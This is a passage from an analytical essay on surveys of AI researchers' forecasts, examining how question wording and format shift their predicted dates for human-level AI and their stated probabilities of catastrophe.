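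On this account, the later date might be better because the people who gave it had thought about what "all" requires. But the list is one-sided, since it draws attention to obstacles and leaves out questions such as how much faster progress might become once machines do most AI research. thezvi takes the opposite view, that researchers probably think more clearly about tasks, and recommends using 2047 as their forecast and treating 2116 as meaningless except for comparison with answers to similar wordings in other years.

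A third estimate in the 2023 survey is closer to the HLMI date than to the FAOL date. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area of AI and what fraction of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If progress continued at a constant rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. This doesn't show that the HLMI date is right, because the median is when half of the areas would reach human level, and HLMI requires even the slowest tasks to be automated. Grace and colleagues also caution that no particular share of areas corresponds to human-level performance on everything.

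### One event or two

Whether the gap is a framing effect depends on what respondents mean by a task. If they mean any piece of work, however large, then running a hospital is a task, and machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The questions are then about practically the same event, so the gap is a framing effect.

But a task can also mean something narrow and well specified, such as drafting a contract or summarising a meeting. An occupation includes deciding which of these things to do, noticing when the plan has gone wrong and keeping track of a project for years. Machines might do each task well when a person sets it up and still be unable to do the whole job. A researcher could then date HLMI before FAOL without contradiction, because the two answers would be forecasts of different events.

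Other answers in the survey limit how much of the gap this can explain. In 2023, the median respondent gave a 60% chance that machines will be vastly better than humans at all professions within 30 years of HLMI. The question counts machines that are vastly cheaper as well as those vastly more capable, so it isn't quite a stricter version of FAOL. By the 60% estimate, FAOL should probably arrive less than 30 years after HLMI, or by about 2077 if HLMI arrives in 2047. The FAOL forecast is about 40 years later than that. Medians from overlapping groups of respondents don't have to fit together exactly, but 40 years is a lot to attribute to the arithmetic.

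AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey* describes a survey in which Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, asked experts when computers might match a typical person in most professions. The median AI expert gave a 50% chance by 2061, the same as ESPAI's HLMI date from the year before, and the median robotics expert said 2065. So asking about professions doesn't always produce dates in the next century. But Walsh asked about an easier milestone than FAOL, because respondents considering "most" professions could ignore the hardest jobs, which seem to determine the FAOL date.

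These readings affect the argument from instability differently. If researchers regard the milestones as one event, then their forecasts depend on something irrelevant, and the gap is a dramatic example in support of the first premise. If they are thinking of narrow tasks, or of adoption, then the questions failed to convey what AI Impacts meant, and the gap reveals little about the researchers' evidence. The 30-year check makes it unlikely that narrow tasks explain the whole gap. But attributing all 69 years to a framing effect is also unjustified while the alternative readings remain open.

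### An experiment that could decide

ESPAI changes the final question and the list of jobs together. A better experiment would include the two missing combinations:

| | Question about every task | Question about every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| No jobs considered first | HLMI in ESPAI | Missing |
| Five jobs considered first | Missing | FAOL in ESPAI |

All four groups would receive the same introduction, including the instructions to assume that science continues undisrupted and to think about feasibility. The dates should differ between the rows if the list of jobs causes the gap, and between the columns if the difference between "task" and "occupation" causes it. In 2023 AI Impacts collected nearly 2,500 usable answers to the two questions, so each of the four groups could have had about 620 people.

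Respondents would then also answer the other question, with half asked about tasks first and half about occupations first. This would show how far apart one person's two dates are. Those who still gave dates decades apart could be asked to name an occupation that machines would be unable to do despite being able to do every task. A researcher with a good answer is forecasting two different events. Someone who has no answer, and who changes one of the dates after noticing the mismatch, was probably affected by the framing. The direction of the change would show which date people trust more on reflection.

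People might make their answers agree just to avoid looking inconsistent, so the analysts should report first answers separately. The second question can't have influenced those.

No survey published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this. The 2022 questionnaire from AI Impacts invited people who had answered about FAOL to comment on how they interpreted the questions, and any comments they left could show whether many of them were thinking about adoption. Grace and colleagues don't use such comments when they discuss the gap in the 2025 paper, where they write, "We do not know what accounts for this gap in forecasts."

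### Which date gets reported

Most people who hear about the survey hear only the earlier date, the one for HLMI. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles citing the 2023 results, taken from the first two pages of a Google Scholar search. Of the seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. The sample is small, but if articles that gave only one date had been equally likely to give either, the chance of all six giving the HLMI date would have been 1 in 64.

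News coverage has also tended to emphasize the forecast for all tasks. VentureBeat reported the 2023 results under a headline about a 50% chance that AI beats humans at all tasks in 20 years, and mentioned FAOL further down. When the journal version came out in 2025, PYMNTS ran the headline *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*.

There are innocent reasons to prefer the HLMI figure. More than twice as many people answered that question, Grace and colleagues put it first in their abstract, and its definition resembles what many writers mean by human-level AI. But the choice greatly affects what the public learns. Someone who was 30 when the researchers answered in 2023 should plan for a change expected in 2047, when they would be 54, but would have to live to 123 to see one expected in 2116. A reader who sees only one of these dates also cannot tell how much the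 forecast depends on the question.

Adamczewski recommends combining the answers into a single estimate, with equal weight on each question, because one headline figure will spread anyway and separate figures let people pick the one they like. The median of the individual curves then gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Adamczewski is only moderately confident that combining the questions is an improvement. If respondents were thinking of two different events, the 2073 figure doesn't forecast either of them. A single estimate could also give a false impression of agreement, because opinion on FAOL is split. For 2080 and 2100, one large group of respondents gives probabilities near zero and another gives probabilities near 100%.

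## Asking for a year or asking for a probability

ESPAI's two question formats provide the best test of whether irrelevant features of a question change researchers' answers. The formats share the same milestone, definition and instructions, and differ only in which numbers the respondent fills in, whereas questions about tasks and questions about occupations may be about different things.

AI Impacts asked some respondents "How many years until you expect" HLMI to reach each of three probabilities, and asked the others "How likely is it that HLMI exists" in 10, 20 and 40 years. (For other milestones the longest period is 50 years. The 40 was a slip in 2016, which the organisers kept so that the rounds would match.)

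Ana, the imaginary respondent from the first section, would give the same curve in either format, with a 50% date 20 years away. If every researcher could report a settled view as accurately as Ana, two large random groups would produce the same aggregate forecast, even if researchers within each group disagreed widely.

In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, people who named years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years ahead, at about 2040, while people who gave probabilities put it 34 years ahead, at about 2057. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers, so it depends on the organisers' decision to give each format to half of the respondents. The 17-year gap between the formats is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, but it can't have caused that shift because both rounds split respondents equally.

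The 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and others found a similar effect with an easier milestone, machines that outperform the typical paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports that naming years instead of giving probabilities made researchers' timelines 57% shorter. That would turn a 50-year timeline into one of about 21 years. In the statistical model behind this estimate, which also included respondents' demographic characteristics, question format was the only significant predictor of timelines.

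### The same point on the curve

Adamczewski gives the median answers from 2023 before any curve fitting:

| | People who named years for 10%, 50% and 90% | People who gave probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10%, 30% and 50% for 10, 20 and 40 years |
| FAOL | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0%, 2% and 10% for 10, 20 and 50 years |

The HLMI answers differ by a factor of two at both points where the formats can be compared. A 10% chance is 5 years away in one format and 10 in the other, and a 50% chance is 20 years away in one and 40 in the other. The FAOL answers can be compared only at a 10% chance, where they nearly agree, at 40 and 50 years.

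Medians allow a direct comparison between the formats. If half of the researchers think HLMI will reach a 50% chance within 40 years, then half should give it at least 50% when asked about 40 years, so the median answer to that question should be 50%. In 2016 it was 30%. The results that AI Impacts published for that round include several such pairs:

| Milestone | Years ahead | Chance according to people who named years | Chance according to people who gave probabilities |
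|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| Truck driver | 20 | 90% | 75% |
| Retail salesperson | 20 | 90% | 60% |
| Surgeon | 50 | 90% | 50% |
| HLMI | 40 | 50% | 30% |
| AI researcher | 50 | 50% | 10% |
| FAOL | 50 | 10% | 3% |

The differences are largest, at 40 percentage points, for surgeons and AI researchers, even though respondents presumably know AI research better than any other job. The gap doesn't grow steadily as milestones get further away, since it is already large for retail salespeople at 20 years. But the answers match exactly only for truck drivers within 10 years, the nearest milestone in the table.

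The effect also appears among non-experts. Grace (2017), in *Some survey results!*, mentions that the organisers saw the same pattern in most of the questions they had tried on workers from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

### Why the answers diverge

In an experiment that compared similar formats on quantities with known answers, people were too confident when they named values and not confident enough when they gave probabilities. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported the experiment in 1974, and Block and Harper (1991) describe it in *Overconfidence in Estimation*. One group estimated quantities such as the Dow Jones average on a future date by naming a low value that they thought had a 10% chance of being too high and a high value that they thought had a 90% chance of being too high. The true value should have fallen between the two 80% of the time,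 but did so only 52% of the time. A second group saw the first group's median answers and judged the odds that each was too high. Block and Harper calculate that ranges this group in effect gave a 32% chance of containing the true value would have contained it 48% of the time.

Tversky and Kahneman explained both errors by anchoring, which means starting from a convenient number and adjusting too little. People asked to name values start from their best guess and don't move far enough to either side, while people asked for probabilities start from 50% and stay too close to it.

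Anchoring can't be the whole explanation even for the overconfidence. Block and Harper found that people who had to write down a best guess first were less overconfident, even though a written guess should be an especially strong anchor.

*Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003) proposes another explanation, that people treat a small sample from memory as if it represented the whole range of possibilities. Suppose someone recalls three similar cases and gives the lowest and highest values as a range that almost certainly contains the answer. If the new case comes from the same population, it is equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth among the four, so it will fall inside the range only half the time. The same three cases are much less misleading when the question asks for the probability that the new case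 exceeds some value. If one of the three exceeds it, the person can answer "one in three", which may be wrong on a given occasion, but such estimates are right on average.

Both theories explain why the formats produce curves of different widths, but neither readily explains why one produces later dates. If Ana adjusted too little, she might name 10, 20 and 35 years, or give probabilities of 40%, 50% and 60%. Her 50% date would be 20 years away in both formats, but in the survey the 50% date doubled from one format to the other. For distant milestones, anchoring on even odds would make the dates earlier rather than later, because it would raise the low probabilities that people give for the next few decades.

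Something else must be moving the dates, and there are several possible explanations. People who name years may start from the present and work forwards, while people who give probabilities may start from zero and work upwards. If both stop too soon, the years will be too early and the probabilities too low. The question about years also presupposes that the milestone will eventually reach a 90% chance, so respondents who doubt this have to write "never" in a box meant for a number.

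Some respondents also misunderstood the question. In 2023 Grace and colleagues discarded answers from 206 people who gave lower probabilities for later years. Those answers cannot be right, because an event that has happened by one year has also happened by every later year. Some of these people also gave probabilities that added up to 100%, as if they were dividing the chances among three periods. Anyone who divided the chances this way without giving falling probabilities would have stayed in the data and made the timeline later. But the 206 were a small minority of the 2,752 people who received such questions, so the mistake would have to be far more common than the discarded answers suggest to double a median.

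Experiments on known quantities give some reason to trust the probabilities more than the years. *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (2008) reports that people gave slightly more accurate and consistent answers when asked for the probability of a given value than when asked for the value that matched a given probability. In *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004), people who produced ranges were overconfident, but the overconfidence almost disappeared when people judged how likely those same ranges were to contain the answer. These results would favour 2057 over 2040. The support is weak, though, because the experiments mainly show which format better captures people's uncertainty, and the participants were not forecasting an unprecedented event decades away.

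The experiments also show that the format of a question affects how much uncertainty people express, even about quantities on which they have some information. Still, knowledge does seem to make it easier for people to judge their uncertainty. Block and Harper asked 100 students for ranges that were as likely as not to contain the true value. Among students who received no warning about overconfidence, the ranges contained the true value 49% of the time for familiar quantities, such as the number of spokes on a bicycle wheel, and 29% of the time for unfamiliar ones, such as the area of Singapore. The students knew that they knew less about the unfamiliar quantities and gave wider ranges, but not wide enough. If the dates AI researchers forecast are more like these unfamiliar quantities than the familiar ones, we should expect a large format effect.

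A survey may be able to test whether researchers have definite opinions that one of the formats distorts. Adamczewski points out that respondents typed numbers into boxes and never saw the curves that analysts fitted to them. A survey could show Ana that her answer of 3, 20 and 66 years implies a 29% chance within 10 years, and ask whether she agrees. If researchers revised their answers until the two groups' curves matched, the original gap would have come from how they reported their opinions. If the curves still differed after everyone had seen both versions, there would be little reason to think the researchers had a definite date in mind before the survey asked for one.

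### From answers to a headline

Analysts add further variation when they turn the answers into a forecast, first by choosing a type of curve. When a gamma curve can't match all three of a person's points, the method used in the published ESPAI results tends to match two closely and ignore the other. In one case, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

This happens because the method treats an error of five percentage points as equally serious at 50% and at 99%. Adamczewski estimates that the method fits more than 15% of responses extremely badly, and instead uses "flexible" curves that pass through all three points. Surprisingly, these curves hardly change the aggregate forecast, perhaps because most of the original fits were acceptable.

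The way of combining the curves matters more. Suppose three researchers give probabilities of 1%, 5% and 90% for some year. The mean is 32% and the median is 5%. Averaging people's dates would not work, because the analysts record "never" as 100 million years. The mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was 784,000 years, and fewer than one "never" per hundred answers would be enough to produce a mean that large. Another method, the geometric mean of the odds, gives more weight to extreme probabilities. It would combine 0.1% and 10% into about 1%, where the ordinary mean gives about 5%. But a single answer of 0% can make the result zero, and many respondents gave 0% or 100%.

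Adamczewski settles on the median, with very low confidence that it is better than the mean. Its main attraction is that it gives the same curve whether one takes the median of the probabilities or of the years. Together with pooling the HLMI and FAOL questions, it changes the forecast considerably:

| Questions | Curves | Method of combining | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
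| HLMI only | Gamma | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only | Gamma | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, weighted equally | Flexible | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Grace and colleagues give 2116 for the 50% date of FAOL. Adamczewski's recalculation gives 2110.)

The pooled forecast reaches 80% in 2103, seven years before the forecast for HLMI alone, even though half of its weight comes from people who were asked about FAOL and gave much later dates. This reversal comes from using the median. A minority with very late dates can keep the mean curve below 80% for a long time, but how late those dates are doesn't affect the median.

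Zhang and colleagues used another method, taking the median across respondents of each of the two numbers that define a person's gamma curve. In their 2019 data, this produced a steeper curve but made little difference to the 50% date. When they applied it to the 2016 ESPAI answers, the 50% date for HLMI was 2058, compared with 2061 under the original method. The choice between these two methods therefore affects the 50% date, which is the one most people quote, much less than the choice of question format does.

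The FAOL answers are harder to summarise because the probabilities for 2100 form two peaks, near 0% and near 100%. Two peaks can form when each person's range of dates is narrow compared with the differences between people. Among those who named years, the 15th percentile answers were 10, 20 and 35 years, and the 85th percentile answers were 100, 200 and 500. The year 2100 was 77 years away, so someone who gave the early set would be almost certain that FAOL had arrived by then. Someone who gave the late set would put the chance below 10%. The mean probability around that date is close to 50%, although few respondents would give a figure near that.

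Some of the polarisation may come from the survey itself. If naming years makes people too confident, as it does with known quantities, their curves will climb too steeply and their probabilities will gather near 0% and 100%. People who gave probabilities add to the lower peak in a different way, since at least 15% of them gave FAOL no chance within 50 years. The survey didn't ask them about any later date, so their probabilities for 2100 come from the curve the analyst chose.

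Adamczewski recommends publishing the range of opinion along with the pooled forecast. For 2048, the middle half of the individual probabilities runs from 1% to 60%, but some of that range reflects differences between questions rather than between people. Adamczewski acknowledges that "purists might wish to say that expert opinion is undefined or unstable" instead of saying that the experts disagree. Adamczewski replies that a useful result requires some pooling, and that researchers who object to combining HLMI with FAOL have already been combining the two formats. The point about consistency is fair, but it doesn't show that the pooled date describes anyone's opinion.

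### What share of the panel will say so

In 2025 a report by the Forecasting Research Institute misstated what one of its numbers meant. The first survey of LEAP, the institute's expert panel, described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The institute reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress 28%.

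The survey had asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. Yarrow Bouchard pointed out the problem on 20 November 2025, in an update to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*. A candidate forecast to win 55% of the vote might have an 80% or 90% chance of winning the election.

The blogger titotal then explained that the answers to the two questions should usually differ. Suppose that an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The average share she should expect is

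0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 35%

According to titotal, the institute scores answers by their squared error, so 35% is her best answer. If it scored them by the size of the error, her best answer would be 20%, the share she expects in the more likely case. If she had answered 23% under the institute's scoring, while expecting the same panel votes in each case, that would mean she gave rapid progress only about a 5% chance.

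Nobody knows how many panel members reasoned like this. The question was three and a half pages long, most of it describing the scenarios, and one respondent, a skilled forecaster, later admitted misreading it. If many others gave their own probability of rapid progress, the original report was close to what they thought, but only by accident. The published average may therefore mix answers to different questions.

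The institute's researchers asked about the panel's future votes because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, but the institute can count votes and reward accurate forecasts. One of the report's authors also defended presenting the results as probabilities, arguing that the panel's collective judgement can stand in for the truth. But the results can be read as probabilities only if respondents expect the panel to be almost unanimous and almost always right.

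By 2 December the institute had corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers argued that the mistake did not greatly affect their main findings, which are based on several questions, and titotal accepted that this was fair.

The correction changed only the description of the answers, so the episode isn't evidence that the experts' views were unstable or poorly grounded. It does show how a precise figure can circulate as expert opinion on a question the experts weren't asked. titotal recommends asking people directly how likely each scenario is, and adding separate questions about how the panel will vote. The institute could then score the forecasts of the vote without guessing what its experts think about AI.

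## How wording changes stated chances of catastrophe

In 2023 AI Impacts asked researchers about catastrophe in four ways. In the general question, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was one of five possible outcomes of HLMI. The direct question, about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, came in three versions. One version named future AI advances as the cause, another named human inability to control future advanced AI systems, and the last asked about AI advances within the next 100 years. Grace and colleagues report these results:

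| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share answering at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming HLMI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

(The paper's text sometimes gives the last column as the share answering more than 10%. That can't be right for the question about control, because if 51% had answered more than 10%, the median would have been above 10%.)

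Three of the four medians are 5%, and AI Impacts concludes in its FAQ that the finding of at least a 5% risk holds regardless of which question is used. The means vary more, and the order of some of them is hard to justify.

The mean answer is about a ninth lower for the version with a 100-year deadline than for the version without one. It should be lower, because any catastrophe within 100 years is also a catastrophe at some time. A small reduction is reasonable if researchers expect most of the danger to come fairly soon, and ESPAI's aggregate forecast puts the chance of HLMI by 2110 at about 80%. But the results would look much the same if many respondents had ignored the deadline.

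### A special case that seems more likely

The version about control breaks a similar rule. If people's inability to control AI destroys humanity, then AI advances have destroyed humanity. AI advances could also do so in other ways, for instance by helping someone to build a weapon that works exactly as intended. So for any consistent person,

P(catastrophe through loss of control) ≤ P(catastrophe from AI advances)

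Yet the special case drew the higher median and the higher mean.

The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated it in 1982 with professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. Another estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The second group gave higher estimates, even though its scenario required an extra event. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

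Naming loss of control may have the same effect, because it gives respondents a way that AI could cause extinction. Respondents who read only "AI advances" have to think of one themselves.

Chance is unlikely to explain the 3.2-percentage-point difference between the two means. The difference is about 2.7 standard errors, and random assignment alone would produce one that large less than once in 100 comparisons. In 2022 the same two versions produced a gap in the same direction, with means of 15.7% and 20.5%, but each group had only about 150 people, so that gap is weak evidence by itself.

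The doubling of the median exaggerates the change in answers, because respondents seem to favour round numbers such as 5% and 10%. In a group of 100 people, 47 might answer at least 10% and the rest 5% or less, with enough 5% answers to make the median 5%. If four people then moved from 5% to 10%, the median would double, but the mean would rise by only 0.2 points. The actual shares answering at least 10% were 47% and 51%, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

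The actual means differ by much more than 0.2 points, so the higher answers must differ too. The middle half of the answers spanned 19 points for AI advances and 29 points for loss of control. If both ranges began at 1%, which is only a guess, they ended at 20% and 30% respectively.

Some of the high answers may come from misreading the question, which asks for the probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" a catastrophe. Someone reading quickly could take the inability for granted and estimate how likely it is to end in catastrophe. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 40% chance that people will be unable to control AI, and a 25% chance of catastrophe if they are. The correct answer is 10%, but a researcher who misread the question would answer 25%. AI Impacts could find out how common this misreading is by asking some respondents to explain the question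 in their own words.

If misreading isn't the explanation, the wording had an effect larger than 3.2 points, because the special case should have had a lower mean than the general case, not just an equal one. For example, if respondents believe that a quarter of the danger comes from something other than loss of control, the mean for loss of control should have been about 12%, seven points below the actual figure.

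### The general question and the direct ones

The gap is larger between the general question about HLMI, which had a mean answer of 9%, and the direct question about AI advances, which had a mean of 16.2%. Unlike the previous gap, this one is between answers from the same people, because nearly everyone answered both the general question and one of the direct ones. The software assigned the direct versions at random, so the people asked about AI advances should also have averaged about 9% on the general question. They therefore gave answers about seven points higher, on average, when asked directly.

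It is hard to see why the direct question should get higher answers than the general one. An "extremely bad" outcome presumably includes extinction and might include much else. The general question also tells respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, which should make a catastrophe more likely, if anything. To give a higher direct answer and be consistent, a person would have to believe either that AI is more dangerous if HLMI never arrives or that permanent and severe disempowerment would not be extremely bad. A few researchers may believe one of these things, but probably not enough to explain the gap.

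One possible cause is the number of options, which also changed the answer in the example of the stranger's bag. A respondent who has no idea might answer 50% to the direct question but put 20% in each of the general question's five boxes. If 24% of respondents did this and the rest gave the same answer to both questions, the mean would be about seven points higher on the direct question, as it was. But the share answering at least 10% would have stayed at 38%, rather than the 47% observed on the direct question, because those respondents' general answers of 20% were already above 10%.

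This explanation also fits poorly with the 2022 survey, in which AI Impacts used the same formats and the means were 14% for the general question and 15.7% for the direct one. The direct figure comes from only 149 people, but if the formats caused the gap, it should have been larger than 1.7 points that year. Over the following year the general mean fell by five points, which on its own would suggest that researchers had become less worried, but the direct mean hardly changed.

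The surrounding questions may have affected respondents' answers about catastrophe. In 2023 AI Impacts added a list of other dangers, such as misinformation and authoritarian control, and asked roughly half of the respondents how much concern each deserved. Grace and colleagues have published the anonymised answers, so analysts could check whether people who saw the list answered the catastrophe questions differently.

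### Percentages and odds

All four questions ask for a percentage, so comparing them can't show whether that format affects the answers. An experiment that Karger and colleagues ran alongside the XPT suggests that the format can have a very large effect, at least for the public.

They surveyed 912 college graduates, who came mostly from the United Kingdom and the United States, according to an account of the project by Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute. The graduates first gave their estimates as percentages. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample saw ten examples of probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. They then filled in the X in "1 in X" for each risk. Karger and colleagues report these medians:

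| Risk by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after examples | First answer divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The 5% and the 1 in 30 million are answers to different questions, though some retellings compare them. Either way, the answers fell by a factor of almost a million. The wording effects within ESPAI are tiny by comparison.

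The lower answers aren't obviously better. Taken literally, they imply that the chance of humanity going extinct by 2100, from any cause, is one-fiftieth of the chance that a particular person will die from lightning. Few people who had considered nuclear war and engineered diseases would think extinction so unlikely.

Perhaps most respondents had no number in mind, only a judgement such as "very unlikely". On a scale from 0% to 100%, 5% expresses that well enough. After an example of 1 in 10 million, 5% looks like a high probability, and expressing the same judgement takes an answer such as 1 in several million.

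AI's share of the total risk is similar in both columns, at 40% in the percentage answers and 50% in the odds answers. Similarly, the prices in Ariely and colleagues' experiments were arbitrary in amount but sensible in order. The graduates may have had a view about how AI compares with other dangers, but not about how large any of these dangers is.

Karger and colleagues changed the examples and the format together, so it isn't clear which mattered more. A fuller experiment would also ask one group for percentages after the examples and another for odds without them. The choice of examples could matter too. If the rarest had been a 1-in-100 risk, odds of one in several million would have seemed a less natural answer.

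Morris (2023) writes in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people usually ignore very unlikely events but give them too much weight when asked about them. At the time, the Forecasting Research Institute was testing other methods, such as asking people whether a risk is larger or smaller than that of being struck by lightning. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the odds experiment with AI researchers.

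### Would AI researchers give smaller numbers in odds?

Katja Grace argues in the AI Impacts FAQ that the effect is unlikely to be a big problem for ESPAI. Someone whose real guess is 0.0001%, but who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see how they would get to 5%. This would be convincing if people started with a tiny number and rounded it. But the college graduates' median for extinction was also 5%, and people from the same sample later gave a median of 1 in 15 million.

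Grace also asks what the higher answers would mean if 5% stands for something tiny. Would 10% stand for less than 2%, and what would 50% stand for? Grace suggests it would be strange if many researchers really thought the risk was above 10% and hardly any thought it was around 5%.

This is a good reason to believe that many of the high answers are sincere, but the median could still be too high. On the general question, 42% of respondents answered below 5%, 20% answered at least 5% but less than 10%, and 38% answered at least 10%. If everyone in the highest group meant what they said, but everyone in the middle group would have given a tiny number when asked for odds, then 62% of the answers would be below 5%, and so would the median. A shortage of answers around 5% wouldn't be so strange if some researchers take the danger seriously and others regard it as remote.

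The FAQ correctly notes that only one study is known to have found the effect, and that answers in odds might be less reliable even if the effect is real. Grace and colleagues add that AI researchers' subject knowledge and quantitative training may make them less susceptible than the public. That is plausible, but a much weaker effect would still matter. If asking for odds reduced researchers' answers by a factor of 100, instead of the 750,000 found for the public, 5% would become 1 in 2,000.

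People who have thought more about the subject give similar or higher estimates of catastrophe than people who have thought less. On the direct questions, the median was 9% among respondents who said they had thought at least "a lot" about how machines smarter than people would affect society, and 5% among those who had thought about it little or very little. If examples of other unlikely events reduced people's estimates, the first group should have given lower numbers, because they have presumably come across such examples already.

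This argument has two weaknesses. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that people may think a lot about the risks because they are already worried, in which case the thinking didn't produce the higher numbers. Thinking about AI risk is also quite different from reading a list of odds. People who discuss the subject usually give their estimates as percentages, so someone who follows the discussion will see many more figures like 10% than like 1 in 300,000.

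(An appendix to the paper has a more dramatic figure, that 71% of the people who had thought a lot gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance. Another table there gives a median of 5% for those who had thought more. Both can't be right if they describe the same group, and the 71% is also hard to reconcile with the 38% for all respondents.)

Superforecasters provide some indirect evidence, since they have a lot of practice with probabilities. In the XPT, their median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% for the AI experts. People with practice may give lower numbers, but 0.38% is still more than 100,000 times the answer the public gave when asked for odds. AI Impacts could easily get direct evidence, because it already assigns versions of the extinction question at random and could ask one group of researchers for an answer in the form "1 in X".

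### What a steady 5% means

The median answer to ESPAI's general question was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, although researchers' timelines moved a great deal over the same period. The stable median doesn't show that researchers have a settled opinion, because a median can stay the same while many answers change. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents answering at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%.

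The median didn't move because it is in the middle of a large block of similar answers. If we rank the 2023 answers from lowest to highest, those of at least 5% but less than 10% run from the 42nd to the 62nd percentile, and most of them are presumably exactly 5%. The median stays in this block unless enough answers cross one end of it. In the FAQ, Grace uses the same property to show that dropouts can't explain the result, because the median would still be 5% even if the least worried 5% of people had left the survey early. That argument about dropouts is sound, but the same property makes the median poor at detecting changes of opinion.

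In 2019, midway through the ESPAI series, a survey by Zhang and colleagues offered the same five outcomes to a similar population. The median for "extremely bad" was 2%, compared with 5% in ESPAI. Its respondents were considering an easier milestone than ESPAI's HLMI, which may explain some of the difference. Still, the steady 5% comes from one series of surveys.

Respondents' answers about how much they had thought about the subject before the survey are more revealing. Only 10.3% said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which the survey illustrated with "This has been a particular interest of mine". It illustrated the lowest option, "very little", with "I can't remember thinking about this". Grace combines the people who chose "very little" or "a little" and reports that their median on the direct questions was 5%, the same as for all respondents.

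Grace's comparison shows, as intended, that researchers worried about extinction did not produce the 5% by replying in large numbers. It also raises the question of where people who have hardly considered the subject get their number. Some may be drawing on what they know about how AI systems work and fail, which is relevant evidence even if they have never applied it to extinction. Others may be choosing a number that means "unlikely, but I can't rule it out", and those answers would be close to non-attitudes.

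The XPT gives some support to the second possibility. The median estimate of the chance of extinction caused by AI was 2% among college graduates and 3% among AI experts, with a 95% confidence interval for the experts of about 0.5% to 10%. If years of work on AI had shaped the experts' estimates, we might expect them to differ more from the graduates'. This evidence is weak, though, because two people can give the same probability for very different reasons, as in the earlier example of the two coins.

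Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts suggests that many lack some of the relevant concepts. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to share some intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such terms. Some experts who hadn't heard of instrumental convergence probably understood the idea without knowing its name. But the idea is central to the usual argument that people could lose control of advanced AI, so a researcher who had studied that argument would probably have met the term.

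People can judge an unfamiliar argument once they hear it. Grace and colleagues gave some respondents a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's concern that an advanced AI will give people "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54% judged this to be a very important problem or among the most important in the field. This result doesn't show whether reading the summary would change their estimates of the chance of extinction, but the survey could test that.

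Researchers' verbal answers are mixed evidence of how seriously they mean the probabilities they give. In 2023, 55% said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. Yet 58% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. If the people who received the first question were typical, at least 13% of researchers held both views. These views are hard to reconcile, because a 5% chance of a crash would justify passengers' worries about a flight. However, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, which suggests that the probabilities reflect some real concern.

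Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey that asked respondents whether they agreed with a statement instead of asking for a probability. Of 327 people who had published at computational linguistics conferences, 36% agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. This is lower than the 58% of ESPAI respondents who gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, even though a catastrophe on that scale need not cause extinction. The surveys differed in population and date as well as in wording, so the comparison is loose, but it is consistent with the idea that some people who write "5%" would not call the outcome plausible.

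The evidence suggests that most researchers would not dismiss the possibility of catastrophe, but that the 5% figure shows little more than that. Most respondents probably translated "unlikely" into a rough percentage rather than weighing evidence about AI. The minority who have thought hard about the subject may have better reasons for their numbers, but they also disagree with one another.

### Disagreement between people

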